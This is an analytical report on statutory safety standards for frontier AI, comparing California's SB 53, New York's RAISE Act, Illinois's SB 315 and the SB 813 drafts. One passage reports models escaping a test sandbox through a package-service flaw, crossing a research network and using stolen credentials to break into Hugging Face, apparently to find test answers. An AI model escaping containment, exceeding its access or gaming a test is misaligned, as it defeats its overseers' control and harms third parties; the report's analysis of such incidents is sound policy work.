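# Statutory safety standards for frontier AI: minimum compliance, best practice and demonstrated outcomes

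## What is a statutory safety standard?

A statutory safety standard is a test for deciding whether a product or activity is safe enough, written by a legislature or under powers it has granted. Meat plants, chemical works and car brakes have long had such tests. The first ones for advanced AI are recent. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024, California and New York passed laws on the most capable models in 2025, and Illinois approved one in 2026. These laws mostly set a minimum, but a few lawmakers have tried to define something higher. The fullest attempt was in the mid-2026 drafts of California's SB 813, which described an "advanced safety standard" for systems that go well beyond what the law already requires, though the enacted version left it out.

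### The models and the harms

The laws apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the laws set the threshold by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets it at more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its stricter duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

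Statutory safety standards for frontier AI address catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think-tank comparison of nine frontier AI laws, bills and voluntary frameworks, found similar casualty and damage thresholds in all the current American bills. European rules also cover violations of rights and environmental harm.

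Regulators can judge food and car safety standards by counting food poisonings and crashes. Frontier AI catastrophes are too rare for this, and no regulator wants to wait for several of them to learn whether a standard works. This makes a standard harder to write for frontier AI than for meat or brakes, however it is worded.

### Four things that go by the same name

People use the word "standard" for at least four things, and arguments about AI law tend to slide between them.

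A *statutory duty* is legally binding because a legislature enacted it. The central duty in SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document describing how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.

A *regulation* is a rule that an agency makes using power a statute gives it. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) describes a typical case. After an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators began looking for new ways to prevent such accidents. In 1990 Congress ordered the Department of Labor to write rules on the subject, and the department's safety agency, OSHA, adopted them in 1992. Congress left details such as the requirement for a compliance audit every three years to OSHA's rule.

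A *technical standard* comes from a standards body and is not binding until a law or contract adopts it. For instance, the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, and the government intends to use it in developing a global standard at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute.

A *company policy* contains whatever the company decides to put in it. Anthropic and OpenAI published early frontier AI frameworks in 2023, before any law required them.

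These four often depend on one another. SB 53 makes a company policy enforceable by requiring the developer to comply with its own framework, though the developer still chooses most of the content. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Read literally, this requires the developer to describe an approach, and a thin one might be enough. In the EU, the AI Act contains the binding duties, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. The European Commission offers the code as a way to demonstrate compliance, but developers may use other appropriate methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes.

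### Measures, results and plans

Whatever its legal source, a standard needs content. Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by the stage of a company's work at which they intervene:

- A **specification standard** intervenes when the company acts. It names the technology to use or the steps to follow.
- An **outcome standard** intervenes at the output. It names a result and leaves the means open.
- A **management-based standard** intervenes at the planning stage. The company must identify its hazards, write down its controls, monitor them and correct failures.

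A factory rule might require a particular ventilation hood, limit the amount of solvent in the air that workers breathe, or require the firm to find out where solvent escapes and plan for it. Coglianese and Lazer call the first two kinds of rule technology-based and performance-based.

In their account, which of these suits a regulator depends on how uniform the firms are and how cheaply the government can measure the result. Where firms run similar operations with stable technology, a specification standard is workable because one prescribed measure will fit nearly all of them. Where measurement is cheap, an outcome standard usually costs less, since each firm finds its own cheapest way to comply. Where an industry is varied or fast-changing and its results are hard to measure, each firm knows far more about its own hazards than the government does, and the best available option may be to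 require firms to plan for those hazards.

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that general-purpose AI models have too many uses, and change too fast, for fixed design rules or a uniform performance test. They make exceptions for narrow systems and for well-understood dangers. An AI-assisted car brake, for example, can take the same test as any other brake. For a well-understood danger, a specific rule can be part of a management-based regime. For example, a law could require a chatbot to give crisis-line information to a user who asks how to harm himself.

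Their argument is only partly convincing for frontier models. Much of it rests on the variety of AI as a whole, from film recommendations to self-driving cars, whereas frontier laws cover a few companies building fairly similar models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European code's safety chapter assumed that it would cover only 5 to 15 providers. The points about the speed of change and the difficulty of measuring the result still apply, and they are probably enough to make a purely prescriptive law become outdated.

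Planning rules have their own weakness, since a firm can plan badly, or plan and then do nothing. Coglianese and Lazer model this with three quantities: the cost of planning (C), the payoff the firm expects from carrying out the plan (E(M)), and the payoff it discovers after planning (M). All of these are private costs and benefits to the firm.

- If E(M) exceeds C and M turns out positive, the firm plans and acts with no law at all.
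- If E(M) is below C but M would be positive, forcing the firm to plan is enough. Massachusetts required factories to plan for using fewer toxic chemicals without requiring them to follow the plans, and about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.
- If E(M) exceeds C but M turns out negative, the firm plans willingly and then has to be pushed to follow through.
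- If E(M) is below C and M is negative, the government has to enforce both planning and follow-through.

Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is the most common. Catastrophic AI risk looks like an example, since most of the damage would fall on people outside the company.

A fourth way to define a duty is by best practice. The law requires what the most careful competent actors in the field now do, rather than specifying a measure, result or plan. The usual term in European statutes is "state of the art". The duty changes as practice in the field changes, without new legislation. But because the standard depends entirely on the field, it will be lax if the industry's firms are careless.

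### One duty, written four ways

Protecting model weights from theft illustrates the differences. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Nearly every framework in the CSIS comparison requires some protection for them.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), defines five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs, SL2 most opportunistic professionals, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 most standard operations by leading state hackers, and SL5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The European code, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, pairs security objectives with lists of measures. The wordings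 below are not quotations, but the specification row follows the code's appendix, the outcome row follows SL3, and the management-based row is close to SB 53.

| Basis | How the duty might read | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security, keep the keys on a dedicated security chip, and recheck access permissions every six months. | Encryption settings, the location of the keys, the dates of the checks. |
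| Outcome | Keep the weights safe from criminal syndicates and from the developer's own staff. | Whether a hired team of attackers, including some with employee access, can get the weights out. |
| Management-based | Work out who might steal the weights, publish a plan for stopping them, follow it, and review it every year. | The plan, its review dates, and records showing that staff follow it. |
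| Best practice | Protect the weights at least as well as the most careful frontier developers do. | The developer's controls, side by side with those of its peers. |

The specification is the easiest wording to inspect, but a developer can meet it in full and still have its weights stolen, because encryption does little against an employee who has legitimate access. The outcome wording is closest to what the public cares about. But a failed test break-in shows only that one team could not get in during the time it had, and a real theft may go unnoticed. The evidence is even weaker at the top of the scale, where RAND defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such attacks, which is hard for an inspector to verify.

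Under the management-based wording, the inspector can check whether a plan exists and whether staff follow it. SB 53 requires the framework to cover theft by internal and external parties, but it does not specify which class of attacker the plan must defeat. The best-practice wording is harder to apply in practice because an inspector would need to see the security arrangements of several rival companies, all of which have good reasons to keep them private.

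Common practice may also fall short of the result people want. RAND's SL2 consists mainly of security fundamentals and the latest industry best practices, but its threat model leaves out insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. No developer has to publish the facts that would confirm this. If the guess is about right, a duty to match the typical developer would have protected against opportunists but not yet reliably against insiders.

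Real standards mix these forms. Under the European code, a developer first names the attackers it means to stop, then adopts the listed measures, many of which it may replace with alternatives that achieve the same objective. An inspector who finds no 256-bit encryption therefore can't rely on a checklist and has to judge whether the substitute achieves that objective. American food regulators also combined forms when they added limits on E. coli and Salmonella to rules that mostly required meat plants to make safety plans.

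### Exceeding the minimum

Suppose a law requires encryption and a check of access permissions every six months. A developer could go beyond the law by doing more of what it requires, such as checking permissions every month. It could also add a newer measure, such as hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the model weights. Or it could get a better result by stopping attackers who would have beaten a system that only complied with the law.

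A developer can easily do one of these without the others. One that reviews 500 people's access every month may be more exposed than one that reviews 20 people's access twice a year, and RAND considers reducing the number of people with access critical to protecting against insiders. Newer measures can also be worse. RAND advises organisations at the SL1 level of investment to rely on existing products, because home-made ones are more likely to add vulnerabilities than to remove them. A developer may also get better results with fewer or cheaper measures, and the European code allows for "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means".

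SB 53 contains a minor example of this ambiguity. It encourages developers to make disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices" but does not specify what would make a disclosure superior.

The ambiguity matters because some safety measures are much more burdensome than others. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the five security levels from model weights to research know-how. They found that the two lowest levels match industry best practice and impose little burden, while the two highest would probably reshape how an organisation works, with isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel. If a law rewarded developers for the number of extra measures they took, they would mostly choose the least burdensome ones.

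### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what the law or its own framework requires, while an adequacy assessment evaluates whether that was enough to make the risk acceptable. A developer whose framework promises protection against opportunistic hackers would pass the audit if its staff kept every promise in the framework. But if its model could give expert help with a biological weapon, an adequacy assessor might still conclude that the developer had planned for the wrong attackers.

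Coglianese and Lazer's model gives a reason to expect this gap. When a regulator can make firms follow their plans but cannot evaluate those plans, firms will tend to write plans that minimise their own costs and then carry them out faithfully. Closing the gap takes expertise that inspectors often lack. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 government report which found that American meat inspectors, though present in every plant, typically did not have the technical knowledge to evaluate the plants' safety plans. If a rule demands "appropriate" procedures, an inspector may have no principled way to decide which procedures are appropriate.

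Current frontier AI laws mostly let developers judge whether their own safety measures are adequate. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the company reviews the adequacy of its mitigations before it deploys a model. The European code goes further by requiring a developer to justify in detail to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable, and to arrange internal and, "as appropriate", external assurance that its risk management is adequate. Even compliance can be hard to verify. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement in California will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Outside assessment is optional under SB 53, but Illinois made it compulsory, according to CSIS.

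A legislature that wants more than the minimum must therefore decide whether to base the higher standard on following emerging best practice, demonstrating safe results, or some combination of the two. It must also decide whether to write the standard itself or delegate the job to a regulator or to private experts.

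## What minimum do frontier AI laws set today?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models that share most of their text. New York and Illinois adopted the compute threshold, the $500 million revenue threshold and, nearly word for word, the definition of catastrophic risk from California's SB 53. All three laws require a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety plan, but none specifies how safe a model has to be.

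Only California's law was in force in 2026. The other two take effect on January 1, 2027, so the evidence on compliance covers one state and less than a year. Congress may also override all three laws.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 is a reduced version of SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the second bill dropped requirements that developers be able to shut a model down completely, have protections in place before training began, hire outside auditors every year and report incidents within 72 hours. SB 1047's fines would have run up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

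The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has two tiers. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer must also:

- publish and comply with a framework covering ten topics, among them capability thresholds, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company;
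- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification;
- add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments to each transparency report, with the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

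Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident. The first is death or injury caused by tampering with or theft of model weights, and the second is death or injury caused by a loss of control over the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

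California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps fines at $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. For the smallest company in the upper tier, one maximum fine would be about 0.2% of annual revenue.

### A duty to describe

For the first topic on the framework list, SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The law does not name any of these standards, even though this topic sounds the most like a safety standard.

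Suppose a framework contained the sentence "We review published standards once a year and adopt those we consider useful." That sentence describes an approach, and a developer that held its annual review and adopted nothing would also have complied with its framework. To set a level of safety, the Legislature would have had to write something like "shall incorporate", followed by the name of a standard or a test for choosing one.

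The other nine topics work the same way. For example, SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it sets capability thresholds, but contains no threshold at which the developer must stop.

The penalty clause supports this reading. It lists four violations: failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with one's own framework. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the clause does not list failure to take due care as a violation.

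SB 53 requires developers to follow the safety commitments they publish, so how much it requires depends on how much the developer has promised. For example, a developer that promises to test every model for help with biological weapons breaks the law if it skips the test to meet a release date, even if nobody is harmed.

### New York's deleted ban

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, did require a specific result. It prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Future of Privacy Forum classifies this ban as strict liability, which normally means liability regardless of fault. But because the ban covered only "unreasonable" risk, it seems closer to negligence, since a court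 would probably have weighed the danger against the precautions available.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She was criticizing the bill as a whole, but her objection fits the ban well, because a developer could not have worked out from the word "unreasonable" what probability of a catastrophe was too high, or who would estimate it. Hochul and the legislature agreed on amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026.

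The final text, on the website of the New York State Senate, repeals the 2025 article and puts a new one in its place. The ban is gone and the maximum fines are a tenth of what they were. Most of what remains follows California, with a few changes:

- The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten topics, where California has only "approaches".
- Incident reports are due within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe that an incident has occurred.
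- A large developer must file a disclosure statement identifying itself and its main owners, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme.
- New York dropped California's sentence encouraging disclosures superior to industry best practice.

How much "in detail" matters will depend on a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can adopt rules to implement the act. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this power broad, but the uses the act spells out are modest. The office may add reporting or publication requirements, and it may let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal standard for incident reporting instead of New York's. The office could probably specify how much detail a framework needs. A rule setting a maximum acceptable risk would be harder to defend, because the act no longer contains a risk limit for it to implement.

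### Illinois's audit

Illinois's SB 315 copies California's framework clause almost word for word and adds a requirement for independent audits of frontier developers. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe Illinois as the first state to require such audits. They say Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026, while Latham & Watkins (2026) give the date as July 7. The framework and audit duties do not begin until January 1, 2028.

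The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require security precautions such as review on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

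The auditor assesses whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the act's framework and transparency section. The act's definitions do not cover that phrase. If a developer had promised twelve evaluations and run eleven, the auditor would have to decide whether the missing one mattered. The report must list and explain any material deviation, and the auditor may recommend improvements to the developer's compliance processes.

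All of this concerns compliance. The auditor comes closest to judging whether the framework is adequate in a required "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. Through that assessment, the auditor would find out if nobody at the company could enforce the framework, but not if it was designed for the wrong attackers, and such a framework could pass every year. The audit also leaves out incident reporting, because that duty is in a different section of the act.

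A developer violates the law if it fails to have an audit or to follow the framework, but an unfavourable audit is not itself a violation. In practice, a bad report would therefore mainly serve as evidence for the state's Attorney General.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
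| **Duty to plan** | Yes, on ten topics | Yes, on the same topics, "in detail" | Yes, in California's wording |
| **Duty to disclose** | Framework and model reports to the public; incidents to the state within 15 days | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report |
| **Duty to follow the plan** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Duty to be audited** | No | No | Yes, yearly, for substantial compliance |
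| **Duty to reach a safe result** | No | No; the 2025 bill had one | No |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The record in 2026

SB 53 partly made an existing practice compulsory. The California Legislature found in 2025 that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, although not all of them reported consistently. The law added a penalty for breaking published commitments.

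KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute's most recent AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. SB 53 lets a company remove such a promise from its framework if it publishes the change and a justification.

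Fortune (2026) reported that in February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said the model had reached that risk level and OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before deployment. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

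The argument is largely about what OpenAI had promised in its framework. SB 53 exempts reasonable, good-faith statements only from its ban on misleading statements. If a court read the framework as the Midas Project does, OpenAI's sincere belief in another reading might reduce the fine but not excuse the violation.

A much more serious event followed in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. KQED reports OpenAI's account of what happened. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service for fetching software packages. The models exploited an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access.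 They then used stolen credentials and other methods to enter Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test.

SB 53 arguably required OpenAI to report the escape to the state. KQED reported that it did not, because the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations of this kind. This slightly oversimplifies the law. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can be a reportable incident even if nobody is injured, and the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit that behaviour, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking. Still, it would be hard to show that the models had used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI in particular, or that catastrophic risk had materially increased. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed a report, since SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public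 records law.

SB 53 requires a framework to cover internal use, including models that circumvent oversight. OpenAI therefore had to have a plan for this sort of event, but it arguably did not have to tell the state when one happened.

California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, refused to give investigators detailed information about the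 incidents, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". That last allegation is close to what SB 53 penalises. California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes, so SB 53 could still be relevant to the case.

OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the hack and to its strengthened safeguards.

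One likely reason for relying on older law is that it lets courts order more than fines, the only penalty in SB 53's penalty clause. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Public nuisance law also lets the state argue that the testing itself endangered the public, regardless of what OpenAI's framework promised. In that sense, general law already contains a rough outcome standard that the frontier AI laws lack, although it is at least as vague as the ban New York deleted. New York's and Illinois's acts expressly preserve duties under other laws.

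### Can a weak plan comply?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that criticised SB 53's enforcement, also objects that a developer can meet the law with a weak plan. The law's text supports this objection, since the developer chooses nearly all of the plan's content and the state can penalise only departures from it. The law may even encourage weak plans, because the Attorney General can more easily prove that a developer broke a specific promise than a vague one. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex gives every company's lawyers a reason to prefer loose wording or to add exceptions.

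OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the hack, it said the law should go further (Fortune, 2026). One expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

The main reply to the objection is that disclosure suits a field whose standards are unsettled. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to secure safety and accountability. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he called for rules informed by empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. If nobody yet knows which thresholds and safeguards are right, a legislature that sets them now will probably get some wrong. Meanwhile, published frameworks let outsiders compare companies and notice broken promises. Wiener gave a more practical defence, telling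 KQED that he had worked with the governor to produce a meaningful bill "that he would sign".

This is a good explanation of why California started with disclosure. Hochul's objection to the RAISE bill shows how hard it is to legislate a required result that nobody can define, and the Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI's framework was public. But it is a weaker argument for stopping at disclosure, which helps to settle standards only if the important facts become public. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, the state keeps incident reports confidential, and the Hugging Face hack may not have been reportable.

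Agencies in California, New York and Illinois will recommend updates to their states' laws, which could raise the minimum once standards settle. California's Department of Technology must send recommendations to the Legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after, but the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* limits them to the definitions of frontier models and developers. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change those definitions by regulation. New York's new office will recommend updates to the act as a whole in yearly reports from 2028. Illinois's emergency management agency will do the same from 2029, a year after the first audits are due.

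## How did California's SB 813 define an advanced safety standard?

In June 2026, State Senator Jerry McNerney rewrote SB 813, a bill pending in the California Assembly, to describe two tiers of AI safety standard, a lower "minimum compliance standard" and a higher "advanced safety standard". Both covered AI systems in general, from companion chatbots to frontier models. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) dates the draft that introduced the tiers to June 16 and the main revision to July 2. McNerney removed both tiers on August 24, before Governor Newsom signed a much narrower bill on September 9.

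A new state commission would have written the standards, which would have been voluntary. No developer would have had to undergo an assessment, and failing to meet a standard would not by itself have made a developer liable. A developer that wanted to show it met the higher standard could have hired an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor the state had designated as expert in this work.

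In *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office compared the scheme to electrical standards and to LEED, a rating system for green buildings. The advanced tier was closer to LEED, whose ratings builders seek by choice, than to electrical standards, which usually become binding when a state or city writes them into its building code.

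### Three tests joined by "and"

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis for a hearing on July 1, contains the June definitions. A minimum compliance standard would set criteria for deciding whether an AI system meets the safety, efficacy, reliability and security requirements of state law. An advanced safety standard would set criteria for deciding whether a system does all of the following:

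- It "substantially exceeds minimum compliance requirements".
- In its design or operation, it "incorporates emerging best practices".
- When someone checks the results, it "achieves demonstrable outcomes" that promote its safety, efficacy, reliability and security.

The definition joined these tests with "and", so it required both best practice and good outcomes.

People who described the bill often focused on either best practices or outcomes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that IVOs would specialise in whether systems "are designed according to industry best practices", and did not mention results. The Assembly Appropriations Committee also left out outcomes when it summarised the advanced tier in August. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that supported the bill, focused mainly on results, saying that the state would set the outcomes it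 wanted and independent experts would verify whether AI systems achieved them. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, called the approach "outcome-based" in a letter, where it also promised a market advantage to companies that adhere to best practices.

### "Substantially exceeds minimum compliance requirements"

The drafts did not define "substantially". They also did not specify how a system had to exceed the minimum, which could be in the number of safety measures, their novelty or their results.

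A more basic difficulty for frontier models is that SB 53 does not set a level of safety for a model to exceed. A developer could go beyond SB 53's duties by publishing a longer framework or reviewing it every month, but neither would necessarily make the model safer. SB 813's test also applied to an "AI system or model", whereas SB 53's duties, such as publishing a framework, fall on developers.

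The test works better where the law sets a requirement for the product itself. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, requires companies to put a hidden label in images, video and audio that their AI systems generate. A commission could measure what share of images still carry the label after cropping or compression, and require a higher share for the advanced tier. The drafts required each published standard to identify the state law and the type of AI system it applied to, so "substantially" could have meant something different for each type.

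On any reading, the advanced standard would have depended on what the law required at the time. If the Legislature later required something that only advanced systems had done before, a system could lose its advanced status without having changed. That would keep the tier above the legal minimum, as its name implies, but a customer comparing assessments from different years would have to know what the law required in each.

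### "Incorporates emerging best practices"

SB 53 refers to "industry-consensus best practices", while the SB 813 drafts used the word "emerging". The difference was probably deliberate, because the drafts also required the commission to keep its standards current with "widely recognized industry standards, and emerging best practices". If the two are separate, an emerging practice is one the field has not yet widely accepted.

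This makes it hard to know which emerging practices are best. The commission could have counted how many leading developers used a measure, looked for evidence that it worked, or relied on expert opinion. If the commission waited for most developers to adopt a measure, the measure would no longer be emerging. If it acted on the first promising results, it might reward a measure that later proved useless or harmful.

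The word "incorporates" is also vague. If the commission recognised twenty emerging practices, a system that used two of them would literally incorporate emerging best practices. A demanding standard would need to specify which practices were essential.

The June draft required the commission to review its standards at least once a year. In July the committee changed this to "regularly", so that the commission would not be constantly reviewing standards as their number grew. That concern was sensible for a small body covering all of AI, but a standard that depends on emerging practice goes out of date faster than most.

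### "Achieves demonstrable outcomes"

The outcome test's wording did not set a level of safety either, although the test sounds like the strictest of the three. The drafts did not specify to whom an outcome had to be demonstrable, or with what evidence. A developer's own test results might have been enough, or the IVO might have had to repeat the tests.

"Promote" is weaker still. Suppose a developer shows that a new filter reduces the share of dangerous requests its model answers from 10% to 8%. This is a demonstrable outcome that promotes safety, even though the model still answers about one dangerous request in twelve.

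Safety, efficacy (how well a system does its job), reliability and security can also conflict. For example, a model that refuses every question about viruses is harder to misuse but useless to a vaccine researcher. The definition joined these four qualities with another "and", but did not specify whether a system had to do well on all of them or could improve one at the expense of another.

### What the commission had to assess

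The June draft gave the commission more guidance in a list of six matters that every advanced safety standard had to cover. For a system "in operation", the standard needed criteria for assessing:

- its safety, efficacy, reliability, security and robustness;
- the reasonably foreseeable risks of developing, deploying, using or misusing it;
- whether the measures for preventing, reducing and responding to those risks are adequate;
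- whether it has reached and kept a level of risk appropriate to its purpose, its foreseeable uses and misuses, the people it affects, and how severe and likely the harm is;
- whether it needs continued monitoring or periodic reassessment;
- whether the developer, or another company responsible for the system, has adopted appropriate internal safety protocols and followed them.

Two of these criteria would have gone well beyond the enacted state laws. Under SB 53 and Illinois's act, a developer complies if it follows its own plan, even a weak one. An IVO applying SB 813's criteria would also have had to decide whether the developer's measures were adequate. The criterion on internal protocols resembles SB 53's duty to follow one's own framework, but it adds the word "appropriate", so an IVO could have rejected a framework designed for the wrong attackers.

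The criterion on the level of risk comes closest to a true outcome standard. It lists what an assessor should consider, but not how to combine those factors or how much risk is too much. For an AI system that sorts customer complaints, the worst harm is modest and the company can estimate its likelihood from experience, whereas a frontier model might cause thousands of deaths, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely that is. New York's deleted ban on "unreasonable risk" left the same questions open, but under SB 813 the commission would have had to answer them before anyone applied the standard.

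IVOs would have had an even harder task. In deciding whether an auditor qualified as an IVO, the commission would have had to consider whether the auditor could verify that a system "has achieved and will maintain" an appropriate level of risk. Verifying that a system "will maintain" that level requires a forecast, which is difficult because developers modify their models after release and users keep finding new ways around safeguards.

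The phrase "in operation" is also ambiguous about timing. Assessing catastrophic risk is most useful before a model is released. If a system is in operation only once customers are using it, no frontier model could have met the standard on the day it came out. On a broader reading, a model is in operation whenever it is running, including during testing and internal use.

None of the six criteria mentions best practice or how far a system exceeds the law. The bill gave no further guidance on what "emerging" and "substantially" mean, so the commission would have had to define them.

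### The July amendments

The committee approved the bill on July 1 by 11 votes to 2, with amendments that McNerney had accepted. Three of the amendments changed the standards, and some of the wording changed again before the Legislature printed the new draft on July 2. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the printed version.

One amendment required the criteria to be "objective and clearly defined". A standard that only called for "robust safeguards" would no longer have been acceptable. The commission might instead have had to specify how many hours outside experts must spend attacking a system and how often they may succeed. This is an improvement, because two IVOs using such a standard should usually reach the same result. But the bill still required the commission to judge whether measures were adequate and risks appropriate. Even if the commission expressed that judgement as a number,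 it would have had to choose the number. The amendment might also have led it to prefer things that are easy to count, such as how often staff recheck access permissions, even if they have little bearing on the risk.

The committee had proposed this requirement for advanced safety standards only. The July 2 draft dropped the words "advanced safety", possibly by mistake. Read literally, the draft required even minimum standards to include criteria for adequate measures and an appropriate level of risk, although SB 53 does not require a developer to achieve either.

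Another amendment allowed advanced safety standards to be authorised by statute. In June, only standards published by the state's Business and Consumer Services Agency could qualify as advanced, whereas minimum standards could also be created by statute. The committee agreed that standards at either tier could be "created or otherwise authorized by statute", which the July 2 draft shortened to "authorized by statute". The Legislature could then have authorised a health agency, for example, to write an advanced safety standard for medical AI.

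The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that the bill did not make clear whether the standards were advisory, "de facto regulatory benchmarks", or conditions for complying with other laws. The amendment did not settle this. The bill defined the minimum as what a system had to meet to comply with state law, so if a statute made an advanced safety standard compulsory, that standard would become part of the minimum and no longer count as advanced.

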